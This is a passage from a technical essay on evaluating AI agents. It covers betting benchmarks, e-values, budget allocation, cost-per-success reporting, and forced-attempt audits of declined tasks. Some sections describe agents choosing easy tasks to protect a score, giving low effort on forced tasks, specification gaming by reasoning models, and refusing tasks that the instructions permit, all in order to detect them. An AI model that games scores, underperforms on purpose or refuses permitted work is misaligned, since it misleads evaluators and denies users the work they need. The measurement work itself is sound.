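The numbers in the flat-stake column are about four times smaller because they are for testing a weaker claim. At fair odds, an agent with no skill breaks even on average with flat stakes, but loses money over time if it stakes 20% of its bankroll on every bet. A flat-stake profit therefore requires only some skill, while positive log growth requires enough skill to offset that loss. Testing for a flat-stake profit is enough to find out whether the agent has any edge, but an evaluator who wants to know whether its bankroll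 will grow needs the longer test.

Skill takes more bets to detect at long odds. Suppose an agent buys contracts at 10 cents that win 11% of the time. Its edge is 10%, the same as on even-odds bets that win 55% of the time, but telling that edge from luck takes about 3,900 bets instead of 400, because most of the profit comes from a few wins.

An agent that bet once on each of a football season's 380 matches at even odds, with a 55% chance of winning each bet, would need more than four seasons to show positive log growth. GPT-5.4 placed only 115 bets per run.

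GPT-5.4's best run depended heavily on one bet. The model staked 8% of its bankroll at a time, and late in the season it bet £8.64 at odds of 10.0 on the Arsenal v Aston Villa match. The bet won and returned £86.40, raising the bankroll from about £108 to about £186. If it had lost and the later bets had turned out as they did, the run would have finished about 28% down instead of 34% up.

### Why five runs of one season are not five seasons

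Repeated runs of KellyBench measure how much the agent's behaviour varies, but not how much its results would vary from one season to the next, because every run faces the same 380 match results. If Burnley loses a match, every run that backed Burnley loses that bet. A model that tends to bet that matches will be high-scoring would probably have profited in all five runs, because 2023–24 happened to be a high-scoring season.

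If any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs carry as much information about the average as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, five runs are worth about 1.7, and no number of runs is ever worth more than 2. Only new seasons can get past that limit.

The uncertainty is large even without this correction. Claude Opus 4.6's five returns have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so the standard error of its average is about 11 points, as large as its average loss. Its rank relative to GPT-5.4 is also uncertain. AI Directory reported that in the first version of KellyBench, with three runs per model, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average loss of 11%, while GPT-5.4 lost 13.6%. The order reversed when Grady and colleagues extended the benchmark to five runs per model. Their statistical test found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.21).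 It did find significant differences between Claude Opus 4.6 and the three weaker models, but the researchers warn that the test pools matchdays from runs of the same season and so may overstate significance.

Two agents are easier to compare when they bet over the same season. If both bet on the same matches, the evaluator can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each matchday and test the differences. This cancels out luck that affects both agents equally, but not luck in matches that only one of them bet on. Even a clear difference shows only which agent did better in that season.

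### Evidence that an evaluator can check at any time

The sample sizes above assume that the evaluator chooses the number of bets in advance and tests once. In a live evaluation, evaluators usually watch the results as they come in. If they check at ten evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the profit is two standard errors above zero, an agent with no edge passes about 9% of the time instead of 2%. If they keep checking forever, it is certain to pass eventually.

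A statistical method called testing by betting avoids this problem. Suppose an agent has no edge, meaning that the expected profit on each bet, given everything that has happened so far, is zero or less. Its expected bankroll then never exceeds its starting bankroll, however it varies its stakes. So the chance of the bankroll *ever* reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the agent could stop betting once it reached that level, and its expected bankroll would exceed what it started with.

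The current bankroll divided by the starting bankroll is called an e-value. An e-value of 20 is evidence against luck at the 5% level, and 100 is evidence at the 1% level. The evaluator can check the e-value after every bet, stop early or continue longer than planned, and these levels still hold. The bets don't have to be independent, as long as each one is fair or worse given what came before. When several bets run at the same time, the evaluator updates the e-value once all of them have settled.

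This freedom requires more bets, as the last column of the sample-size table shows. A Kelly bettor with a 60% chance of winning each bet typically needs about 150 bets to reach an e-value of 20, compared with 96 for a single planned test of flat-stake profit.

E-values also work for runs that share a season, because the average of several e-values is an e-value however closely the runs are related. For KellyBench, this is the average final bankroll divided by the starting bankroll, so the average return is useful even though it doesn't match the reward. GPT-5.4's average is 0.92, which is no evidence of an edge. For successive seasons, the evaluator can multiply the e-values instead, so an agent that tripled its bankroll in each of three seasons would have a combined e-value of 27.

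An agent that forecasts well can still have a low e-value if it stakes badly. For example, an agent that wins 60% of its bets at even odds but stakes half its bankroll each time will see its e-value shrink towards zero. The evaluator can calculate a second e-value by applying a cautious staking rule, such as half Kelly, to the probabilities the agent stated before each bet. If the second e-value grows while the agent's own bankroll shrinks, the agent can forecast but stakes badly. The evaluator has to choose the rule before the first bet, because the best of several rules picked afterwards may have done well by luck.

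## Charging for the effort an agent commits

An agent that works on several tasks from one budget has to divide its money, time or computing power among them, as a bettor divides a bankroll among bets. It can fail by working badly on a task or by using up the budget on one it was unlikely to solve. To tell these failures apart, the evaluator has to know what the agent could have achieved by dividing the same budget differently.

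### Dividing $50 among three tasks

A success curve gives an agent's chance of solving a task at each level of spending. Suppose an agent has $50 to spend on three tasks with the following success curves, and that spending an amount between two listed levels gives the same chance as spending the lower one.

| Task | $10 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Z | 30% | 55% | 55% |
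| Y | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The best division is $20 for X, $20 for Z and $10 for Y, which gives 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.05 = 1.30 expected successes. An agent that spends all $50 on Y can expect only 0.40, or 31% of the best possible result, however well it works on Y.

The best division of the budget depends on how much each task is worth, so the evaluator has to announce those values along with the budget. If Y is worth ten times as much as X or Z, spending everything on Y is worth 4.0, compared with 1.75 for the first division. Spending everything on Y becomes the better choice when Y is worth about 3.6 times as much as the others.

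The best allocation also changes with the budget. With $80 and equal values, the agent should spend $10 on X, $20 on Z and $50 on Y, for 1.55 expected successes. An agent that always spends the next $10 where it adds most would not find this allocation, because the first few $10 steps on Y add almost nothing.

Curves like Y's are common. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems stayed near zero until it had written some minimum amount, then rose steeply and levelled off. When curves are smooth, the best way to divide a budget is to fund the chosen tasks until the last dollar spent on each adds the same expected value, and to give nothing to tasks that would return less than they cost. Wan and colleagues built a method that predicts the minimum for each problem and abandons problems whose minimum doesn't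 fit the budget. On tight budgets, it was up to three times as accurate as an equal split.

To measure the curves, the evaluator runs the agent on each task separately, several times at each of several spending limits. The agent should know the limit, because it may work differently with $10 than with $50.

### Three ways to report cost

The simplest method is to give every agent the same budget and count successes, as FrontierMath Erdős did with its $300 limit. This is fair at that budget, but it gives no credit for spending less, and a developer can pick the budget at which its own agent leads. The budget's unit also matters, because two agents with the same limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) can have very different bills. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found that the same model used up to 12 times as many tokens with one set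 of surrounding software as with another.

The second figure to report is cost per success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a single problem as the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At $10, X costs about $17 per success, Z costs $33 and Y costs $200. The figure is infinite for any problem the agent never solves, so for a whole pool it is better to divide total spending by total successes.

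Leaving failures out of the cost makes this figure look much better. An agent that spends $10 on each of 20 tasks like Y can expect one success and 19 failures. It spends $200 to get that success, including $190 on failures, but a report that counted only the successful attempt would give a cost of $10. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) calculates its efficiency figures from successful attempts only. The omission can be large, because failures often cost more than successes. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that failed attempts at software tasks used, on average, four times as many resources as successful ones. If half of all attempts fail and each failure costs four times as much as a success, the true cost per success is five times the cost of a successful attempt.

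An agent can also lower its cost per success by declining every task except X. It then pays $17 per success, compared with $38 under the best division of the $50, but solves an average of only 0.6 tasks out of three. The report should therefore always include the success rate on the whole pool.

Even a cost per success that includes failed attempts can mislead, because it holds only if the agent can keep retrying with the same chance each time. Two independent $10 attempts at X would succeed at least once 84% of the time, but the actual success rate on X at $20 is only 70%. Once the first $10 has failed, the next $10 has a 25% chance of success, so from that point a success costs $40 rather than $17.

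If a person takes over whatever the agent fails to finish, the evaluator can report the expected cost of getting the task done instead:

cost of the attempt + chance of failure × cost of the person

If a person charges $100 to do a task, Z costs $65 when the agent may spend $20 on it. Y costs $105 with a $10 attempt and $110 with a $50 attempt. Both are more than $100, so the agent should hand Y to the person without attempting it.

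Rankings by resources used per success can also reverse as tasks get longer. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, compare a smaller model that gets each step right 95% of the time with a larger one that gets 99% right but uses ten times as much energy per step. On a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, their success rates are 36% and 82%, so the larger model uses only about four times as much energy per completed task. Beyond roughly 56 steps, it uses less than the smaller model. An average over short and long tasks would hide this reversal.

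The third report plots the success rate on the pool against cost at several budgets. It is the most informative of the three because it shows the budget at which one agent overtakes another. But a developer can still tune a different set-up for each budget and leave out the cost of tuning, or end the plot just before a rival catches up. The evaluator should fix the budgets and settings in advance and include every run.

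The plotted curve won't always rise. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 command-line tasks at several effort settings. At "extra high", the model solved five tasks it had failed at "high" but failed eight it had solved, so the total solved fell from 76 to 73. With one run per setting, this drop could easily be chance. The increase in cost is clearer, since on tasks the model solved at every setting, extra high cost 2.5 times as much as low.

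### Experiments with a shared budget

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how agents divided a budget with the best division their success curves allowed. They gave each model six problems at once, in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a single budget of tokens or tool actions. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. To estimate the success curves, they ran each problem alone five times at each of five spending levels. They then searched all 46,656 ways of assigning a level, or nothing, to each problem to find the best division.

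Across six models, the best division beat the agent's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied it in the other. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 correct answers out of six. The gap was usually smaller with tools, and Claude Opus 4.8 with tools and the looser budget came within 3% to 11% of the best division.

Some of the gap is probably an artefact. If a problem has a true 50% chance of success at all five levels, and the budget covers any of them, the highest of the five measured rates will average 75%, because each rate comes from only five runs. Searching for the best division favours these lucky rates. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the division using half of the runs and scoring it on the other half. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because a fixed division doesn't let an agent use effort left over from solving one problem on another.

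Other results from the same experiment don't depend on the search. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the problems, yet without tools every model did worse on the last problem than on the first, at both budgets. With the tight budget, the models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 17%. They apparently allocated output by order of appearance instead of by expected gain.

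Making agents try every problem once before putting more effort into any of them sometimes helped. This rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 on the same budget, but it cut another model's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers suggest that a quick try is useful in programming because tests show whether more work will be worthwhile, while the other subjects give weaker signals.

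Agents can also lose by attempting too little. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose among 12 contest problems and charged them credits for tokens, tests and hints. GPT-5-Codex had the highest single score, 29 points against 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini attempted more problems and won about 70% of their contests. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-Codex was the more capable solver and lost because it was too cautious. That may be right, but one high score could be luck, and they did not measure success curves that would show whether GPT-5-Codex could have solved the problems it skipped.

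The same gap weakens their conclusion that ability, rather than budget, limited Gemini's performance. Halving the budget cut Gemini's average from 13.2 points to 8.3, while doubling it made almost no difference. But doubling the budget would also make almost no difference if the agent wasted the extra credits.

Having agents do real work in such a test matters because it can change their choices. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave four models a fixed budget for building reusable tools. All four chose nearly optimally when the tools were only descriptions in a text puzzle, but not when the models had to write the scripts.

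### Scoring the decision to stop

Stopping is like declining a task, except that the agent has already spent money it can't recover. It should therefore weigh only the further cost against the further chance of success. After a failed $10 on X, another $10 is worth spending only if a success is worth more than $40. When tasks share a budget, the agent should also consider what the $10 would achieve on the other tasks.

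To score these decisions, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened if the agent had continued. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed them step by step. At each step, they asked the model to estimate how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called success feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

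Although these warnings came late, stopping whenever the model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a success. Suppose an agent fails 40 tasks out of 100 and spends $10 on each failure. If early stopping saves half of the $400 spent on failures but loses three successes, it is worthwhile only when each success is worth less than about $67.

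An agent can also continue too long after finding the answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes a model that had the correct answer to an arithmetic puzzle after 512 tokens and reasoned for another 548. Where a reliable check exists, the evaluator or the user can decide when to stop instead. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and raised it only after a failed check. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, because every task that failed at lower effort still got an attempt at the highest. It also cost less for most of the commercial models, though the saving depends on having a check that catches wrong answers.

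### Models that keep reasoning on problems beyond them

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied what they call futile reasoning, in which a model produces a plausible but wrong solution to a problem it can't solve. They used Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. These puzzles need no outside knowledge, and the researchers could make them harder by giving more numbers, from three up to eight.

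Under ordinary instructions, the five models tested almost never gave up. A prompt that encouraged them to admit defeat helped some models, but the rate of futile attempts stayed above 80% on the hardest puzzles. The researchers also sampled several answers to each puzzle from one model, Qwen3-32B, and called a puzzle solvable if more than half were correct. The model attempted a puzzle beyond its ability in 20% of cases and refused one it could solve in 3.4%. The futile attempts used two to three times as many tokens as proper refusals.

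Guan and colleagues then trained two smaller models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the penalty for a confidence target of 50%. The reward alone failed for the 8-billion-parameter model, because the model hardly ever refused during training and so had few refusals to learn from. The researchers therefore added each failed attempt to the training data, keeping its reasoning but replacing the wrong answer with a refusal and a short account of what the model had tried.

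The futile rate is the share of unsolved puzzles on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. After training, it fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and both solved slightly more puzzles. The training carried over only partly to Sudoku. The smaller model's futile rate there fell from 89% to 43% with little change in accuracy, while the larger model's fell from 80% to 36% and its accuracy dropped by 6 percentage points.

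The futile rate is the same measure as AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, and a model can likewise score well on it by refusing almost every task. With one of the other training methods, the smaller model's futile rate on Sudoku was only 5%, but it refused 95% of the puzzles and solved none.

The futile rate does not measure wasted effort either. The reward includes no penalty for tokens, and the rewritten examples put the refusal after a full failed attempt, so they teach the model to admit failure more directly than they teach it to stop early. Even so, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's responses to the GPQA science questions were 25% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. An evaluator who wants to reward early stopping should subtract a per-token penalty from the score and announce its size before the run.

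## Comparing agents that attempted different tasks

To compare two agents fairly, an evaluator has to know how each would have done on the tasks it declined. Comparing them only on the tasks both attempted doesn't provide this information. Agents A and B both attempted the 50 easy tasks, where A solved 45 and B solved 43. Because B chose only those tasks, the comparison may overstate B's ability, and it gives no information about the other 50 tasks.

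*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats declined tasks as missing data. It defines an agent's counterfactual score as its expected score if it had not been allowed to decline. In the paper's example, a customer is choosing between two image-recognition services. Each has a free version that declines some images and a paid version that never does. The customer has seen only the free versions but wants to know which paid version is better.

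An evaluator can estimate the missing results with a statistical model, or make the agent attempt some of the tasks it declined.

### Item response theory

Educational testers compare people who took different tests with item response theory. It gives each person, or agent, one number for ability (θ) and each task one number for difficulty (b). In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the agent's chance of solving the task is

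1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if the agent's ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. Plotted against ability, these chances form an S-shaped logistic curve. Some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others, so a common extension multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, θ − b, by a separate number for each task. Guo and Xu (2019) use this extension in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*.

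Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Suppose the difficulties estimated from many other agents' results are −2.2 for the easy tasks, 0 for the medium ones and 2.2 for the hard ones. A's success rates of 90%, 50% and 10% all fit an ability of 0. B's 86% on the easy tasks fits an ability of −0.38. B therefore ranks below A, although its success rate on attempted tasks is 24 percentage points higher. A would have received the same estimate if it had attempted only the easy tasks.

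The model also predicts the missing results. With an ability of −0.38, B has a 41% chance of solving each medium task and a 7% chance of solving each hard one. It would therefore solve about 14 of the 50 tasks it declined, for a total of 57.

These predictions need good difficulty estimates, which take a lot of data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those based on large samples of people.

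### When the model corrects for choice

The estimate of 57 assumes that a single ability describes B on every task. B attempted no medium or hard tasks, so we can't check this assumption from its results.

Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, showed that if people choose their own questions, standard item response models remain valid only under two conditions. Given the recorded answers, people's choices must not depend on their ability, or on how they would have done on the questions they skipped. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, explain that the second condition means people can't tell which questions they would probably get right. An agent with real skill at selecting tasks can tell, so it violates this condition.

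Some selection is harmless. An adaptive test picks each question using the person's earlier answers, which are already in the data. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call this internal selection in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*. An agent that chooses tasks by difficulty alone attempts typical tasks at each level, so its selection is also harmless if the evaluator already knows the difficulties from other agents and the curve fits.

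The correction fails when a task is harder for one agent than its difficulty figure suggests. Suppose a pool has 25 algebra tasks and 25 geometry tasks, all with a difficulty of 0. Agent G solves 90% of algebra tasks and 10% of geometry tasks, while Agent H solves 60% of both. If G attempts only the algebra tasks, the model estimates its ability at 2.2 and predicts that it would solve 45 of the 50 tasks. G would actually solve 25, fewer than H's 30. Estimating a separate ability for each subject wouldn't help, because G has no geometry results.

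Choice can also distort estimates of task difficulty. Pena and colleagues describe a simulation by Bradlow and Thomas in which 5,000 people answered 50 compulsory questions and one question from each of 75 pairs. When people's choices depended on which question they would get right, the model underestimated the difficulty of the paired questions and, to a lesser extent, the compulsory ones. An evaluator should therefore estimate difficulties only from runs in which agents had to attempt every task.

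### What happened when students chose their questions

Exams have offered a choice of questions since at least 1858, according to *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013). An earlier version of the American Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam let students pick three of five problems, which allows ten combinations. *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?* (Wainer, Wang and Thissen, 1991) explored how item response theory might put such combinations on a common scale.

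The same researchers, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), then checked whether the necessary assumptions hold. *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* reports an experiment in which students chose among multiple-choice questions but then had to answer all of them. According to Patterson, there were 20 AP chemistry questions, and students made choices within three pairs. The report's catalogue abstract lists 213 students, but Pena and colleagues give 225.

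In one pair, question 12 was much harder than question 11, and only 20% of students preferred question 12. Those students did far better on question 11, so they had chosen badly. The students who preferred question 11 did better than the other group on both questions. If the examiners had seen only the answers to the chosen questions, they would have compared a stronger group on question 11 with a weaker group on question 12, and overestimated the difference in difficulty.

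Thissen and colleagues concluded that fair choice of exam questions is "only possible when it is unnecessary". If two questions are equally hard for everyone, students gain nothing by choosing between them. If they aren't, the examiner has to adjust the scores, which requires knowing how students would have done on the questions they skipped. A successful adjustment also removes the advantage of choosing the easier question.

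People don't always choose this badly. Patterson describes an experiment by Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang in which students picked one of two essay topics and then wrote on both. Between 61% and 92% of students, depending on which topic they preferred, scored higher on the one they had picked. In a separate study of school assessments in grades 3 and 5, the students who chose the easiest questions tended to have below-average scores, the opposite of the chemistry result. An evaluator therefore can't assume that agents that attempt harder tasks are either stronger or weaker than others.

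### Using refusals as evidence

An agent's choice of tasks can itself indicate how capable it is. Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, found that people's choice of questions alone can measure their proficiency about as reliably as marking their answers. In the chemistry experiment, people who preferred question 11 tended to be more proficient. Scoring agents this way would take very little work, because they wouldn't have to attempt the tasks. But a developer who knew which choices earned a high score could train an agent to make them.

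*A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests* (Culpepper and Balamuta, 2015) avoids missing data with a design called "answer two, choose one". Its experiment suggests that people's choices were about as informative as their answers. This design would suit agents whose attempts use few resources.

Where agents really do leave tasks unattempted, a model can treat each refusal as data. Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, estimate a person's willingness to answer (V) as well as their ability (U):

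log odds of a correct answer = αU − β
log odds of answering at all = γ₁U + γ₂V − δ

The Greek letters are constants for each question. If γ₁ is zero, refusals carry no information about ability and the evaluator can ignore them. If γ₁ is positive, more able people answer more often, as expected on a test that penalises mistakes.

This model can distinguish a cautious agent from a weak one, but it assumes that, once ability and willingness are accounted for, whether an agent attempts a task is unrelated to whether it would solve it. Guo and Xu relax this assumption by making a question less likely to be missing if the person would have answered it correctly. Their model also distinguishes questions that people skipped from those they never reached. However, nobody observed the answers people would have given to the questions they refused, so the link between refusals and those answers depends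 heavily on the model's assumptions.

Some of these models also need far more data than any evaluation could supply. Pena and colleagues calculate that one of them, which has parameters for every possible combination of choices, would need data from over 900 trillion people if each person chose 20 of 50 questions.

In the simulations of *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, counting missing answers as wrong could make average scores too low, while models that assumed a refusal revealed nothing about that particular answer typically made them too high. For B, counting every declined task as a failure gives 43, and the Rasch model gives 57. B's true total may well lie between the two, but it could fall outside that range.

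### The forced-attempt audit

The most reliable remedy is to collect some of the missing results. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, conclude that a test with choice needs answers from an unselected sample of fully motivated people. This is easier with agents, because an evaluator can tell an agent to attempt a random sample of the tasks it declined (a forced-attempt audit). The agent should have the same tools, budget and number of tries as it had on the tasks it chose.

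Suppose B has to attempt 20 random tasks from the 50 it declined, and solves 4. That 20% success rate suggests it would have solved about 10 of the 50, so its estimated total is 43 + 10 = 53.

A standard 95% interval for 4 successes out of 20 is about 8% to 42%, or 4 to 21 of the declined tasks, so B's total could be roughly 47 to 64. A's 62 is inside that range, so the audit doesn't clearly separate the two agents, although it makes a large lead for B very unlikely. Without the audit, B's total could have been as high as 93.

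That interval treats the declined tasks as a sample from an unlimited number of similar tasks. If the evaluator cares only about this pool, the interval is narrower because the results for 20 of the 50 tasks are already known from the audit. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the pool, assuming B solves 20% of the audited tasks in each case.

| Declined tasks audited | Solved | Estimated total | Range for this pool |
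|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 53 | 45 to 69 |
| 20 | 4 | 53 | 48 to 62 |
| 30 | 6 | 53 | 49 to 59 |
| 40 | 8 | 53 | 51 to 56 |
| 50 | 10 | 53 | 53 |

With 30 audited tasks, B's range falls below A's 62. The evaluator should choose the audit size in advance, because adding tasks until the ranges separate would increase the chance of finding a difference that isn't real.

In a large pool, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many tasks the evaluator audits and very little on their share of the pool. Suppose an agent declined 2,500 of 5,000 tasks. If the evaluator made it attempt 200 of those and it succeeded on 20% of them, the audit would estimate its success rate on the whole pool to within about 2.7 percentage points. The audit would require 8% as many attempts as forcing all the declined tasks.

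When attempts take little time or compute, the evaluator can have the agent attempt every task it declined. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) let language models decline factual questions, then asked for a best guess on every question they had declined. The paper tested several prompts with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. With a prompt that told it to say "I don't know" when unsure, the model answered 29% of the questions and got 78% of those right. With a prompt that announced rewards for right answers and for declining, it answered 56% and got about 65% of those right.

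Those success rates differ by more than 13 points, but most of the gap comes from which questions the model answered. The published figures imply that, with its guesses included, the model got about 48% of all questions right under the first prompt and 45% under the second. They also imply that 36% of its guesses were right under the first prompt and 20% under the second, so the first prompt made it withhold many more correct answers.

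### Weighting tasks by their chance of selection

An audit can select declined tasks with different probabilities. For example, hard tasks may cost much more to run, so the evaluator may want to make the agent attempt fewer of them. To correct for this, the evaluator divides each result by the probability that the agent would attempt the task. A task with a 50% chance of being attempted counts as two tasks, and one with a 25% chance counts as four.

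The tasks B chose have a probability of 1, so its 43 successes on them count once each. In the audit above, each declined task had a 20 in 50 chance of being selected, so its weight is 2.5. B's 4 successes on the audited tasks therefore count as 10, which gives the same total of 53.

Suppose the evaluator forces B to attempt 15 of the 30 medium tasks and 5 of the 20 hard ones. Each medium task gets a weight of 2 and each hard one a weight of 4. If B solves 4 medium tasks and no hard ones, the estimate is 43 + 8 = 51. Without weights, the evaluator would again get 53, which is too high because the sample contains too many medium tasks.

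Weighting works only if every task has some chance of being attempted. If the evaluator never forces tasks that cost more than $100, no weight can make the cheaper tasks represent them. The audit results would look the same whether B could solve all of the expensive tasks or none. Choe and colleagues show that, for this reason, nobody can work out the counterfactual score of a system that always declines certain inputs. They suggest that safety-critical applications may need a policy that requires some attempts. An evaluator who can't force certain tasks should report the highest and lowest totals those tasks would allow.

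Very small selection probabilities also make the result unreliable. A task with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times if it is selected, so one lucky success can change the whole result.

Choe and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by combining weights with predictions. The evaluator predicts the result on every declined task, then uses the audit to correct the predictions. For B, the Rasch model predicted 13.6 successes on the 50 declined tasks. Suppose the random sample of 20 contained 10 medium and 10 hard tasks, although 60% of the tasks B declined were medium. The model would predict 4.8 successes in that sample. B solved 4, which is 0.8 fewer than predicted, and weighting by 2.5 turns that shortfall into 1.9. The corrected estimate is 13.6 − 1.9 = 11.7, for a total of about 55. This is higher than 53 because it allows for the extra hard tasks in the sample. Poor predictions would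 make the estimate less precise, but random selection with known probabilities would still keep it right on average.

The evaluator has to choose at random, before the agent starts work, the runs in which it will be forced to attempt the task. An agent may attempt a task in one run and decline it in another, but relying on this natural variation instead of forcing is risky when the agent reasons before it decides. Suppose an agent works on the same task in ten runs, finds the answer in five and submits it, and declines in the other five because it found nothing. Its success rate on attempts is 100%, and weighting can't recover its real chance of success, which is 50%.

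### Whether the agent tries as hard when forced

Wainer and Thissen's condition that people be fully motivated applies to agents too. An agent assigned a task it would have declined may give up early or submit a token answer. If low effort had halved B's successes in the audit, B could have solved 8 of the 20 tasks at full effort, and its estimated total would be 63 instead of 53, slightly above A's 62.

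Several precautions make this less likely. The evaluator should present the task in a new session with no record of the earlier refusal, remove the option to decline, and keep the instructions the same as for chosen tasks in every other respect. A success should earn the usual points, and the agent should not be charged for failing or for effort within the limit. Otherwise, an agent that expects to fail has a reason to stop early and save money.

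The evaluator can then test for low effort by mixing in tasks that the agent chose to attempt. If B solves 17 of 20 easy tasks when it is free to decline but only 10 of 20 similar ones when forced, the forced format is probably lowering its performance. This check can miss smaller drops. It can also miss low effort on difficult tasks, because an agent may try hard on forced tasks only when they are easy.

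Records of time, tokens and tool calls help show how hard the agent tried on the difficult tasks. If it usually spends $8 on a medium task but stops after 50 cents on a difficult one it was forced to attempt, someone should read what it did. Low spending alone doesn't prove low effort, because the agent may have seen quickly that it had no useful approach. A better test is to choose half of the audit tasks at random and tell the agent to keep working on those until it has tried several approaches. If its success rate is clearly higher on that half, its results under the ordinary instructions understate what it can do.

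Some agents will refuse tasks even when the instructions don't allow it, as a model with safety filters may do with biology questions. To estimate ability, the evaluator should treat the results of those tasks as still missing and widen the range accordingly. If B had refused 5 of its 20 forced tasks and solved 4 of the other 15, its success rate on the sample could be anywhere from 20% to 45%, before accounting for sampling error.

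## Checking whether the agent scores well by choosing easy tasks

An audit shows how an agent would have done on the tasks it declined, but not why it declined them. Three agents can attempt the same tasks and get the same results for different reasons. One sensibly declines tasks it has almost no chance of solving. Another habitually picks easy tasks, whatever the evaluator rewards. The third picks easy tasks because the score rewards them, in which case the evaluator should change the score.

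### Changing the score but not the tasks

To tell these agents apart, the evaluator can offer the same tasks under a different scoring rule and see whether the choices change.

Suppose agents J, K and M each face the pool of 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard tasks. The evaluator announces that it will rank them by success rate on attempted tasks, and each agent attempts only the easy tasks and solves 45. J can't solve any of the medium or hard tasks. K and M could both solve half the medium tasks and a tenth of the hard ones, but K always picks easy tasks, while M picks whichever tasks give it the best expected score. In new sessions, the evaluator announces that a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 0.05. An attempt now raises an agent's expected score whenever the chance of success is above about 5%.

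| | Attempts under the old rule | Attempts under the new rule | Solves of the 50 harder tasks, if it has to try them |
|---|---|---|---|
| J (the rest is hopeless) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| K (habit) | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| M (follows the score) | 50 | 100 | 17 |

The new rule identifies M, and a forced-attempt audit then separates J from K. Without the small penalty, J would lose nothing by attempting hopeless tasks and could look like M.

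M did what the evaluator said would count, so it has not necessarily done anything wrong. It is more worrying if an agent knows the user needs as many tasks solved as possible and still picks the easy ones to protect its score. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its designers didn't intend. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially. An evaluator should therefore include some runs that state only the user's goal, with no scoring rule, and compare the agent's choices with those it makes when the rule is stated.

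An agent whose choices don't change between the two versions of the instructions may be unable to apply the rule, like the small models in Moon's experiments. A few practice tasks with stated chances of success will show whether it can. The two versions should also differ as little as possible, because unrelated differences in wording can affect the choices too.

The test also needs enough tasks. If the pool has 50 harder tasks, a rise in coverage from 20% to 50% of them is more than three standard errors, but a rise from 20% to 30% could easily be chance.

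### What models choose when they are free to

Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models in the potion game. Players saw only whether each attempt had worked. They chose freely for 144 turns, then took a surprise test in which every potion came up four times. The researchers offered the human players no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

| | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the previous choice | Success while choosing | Success on the test |
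|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur (trained on psychology experiments) | 63% | 35% | 26% | 17% |

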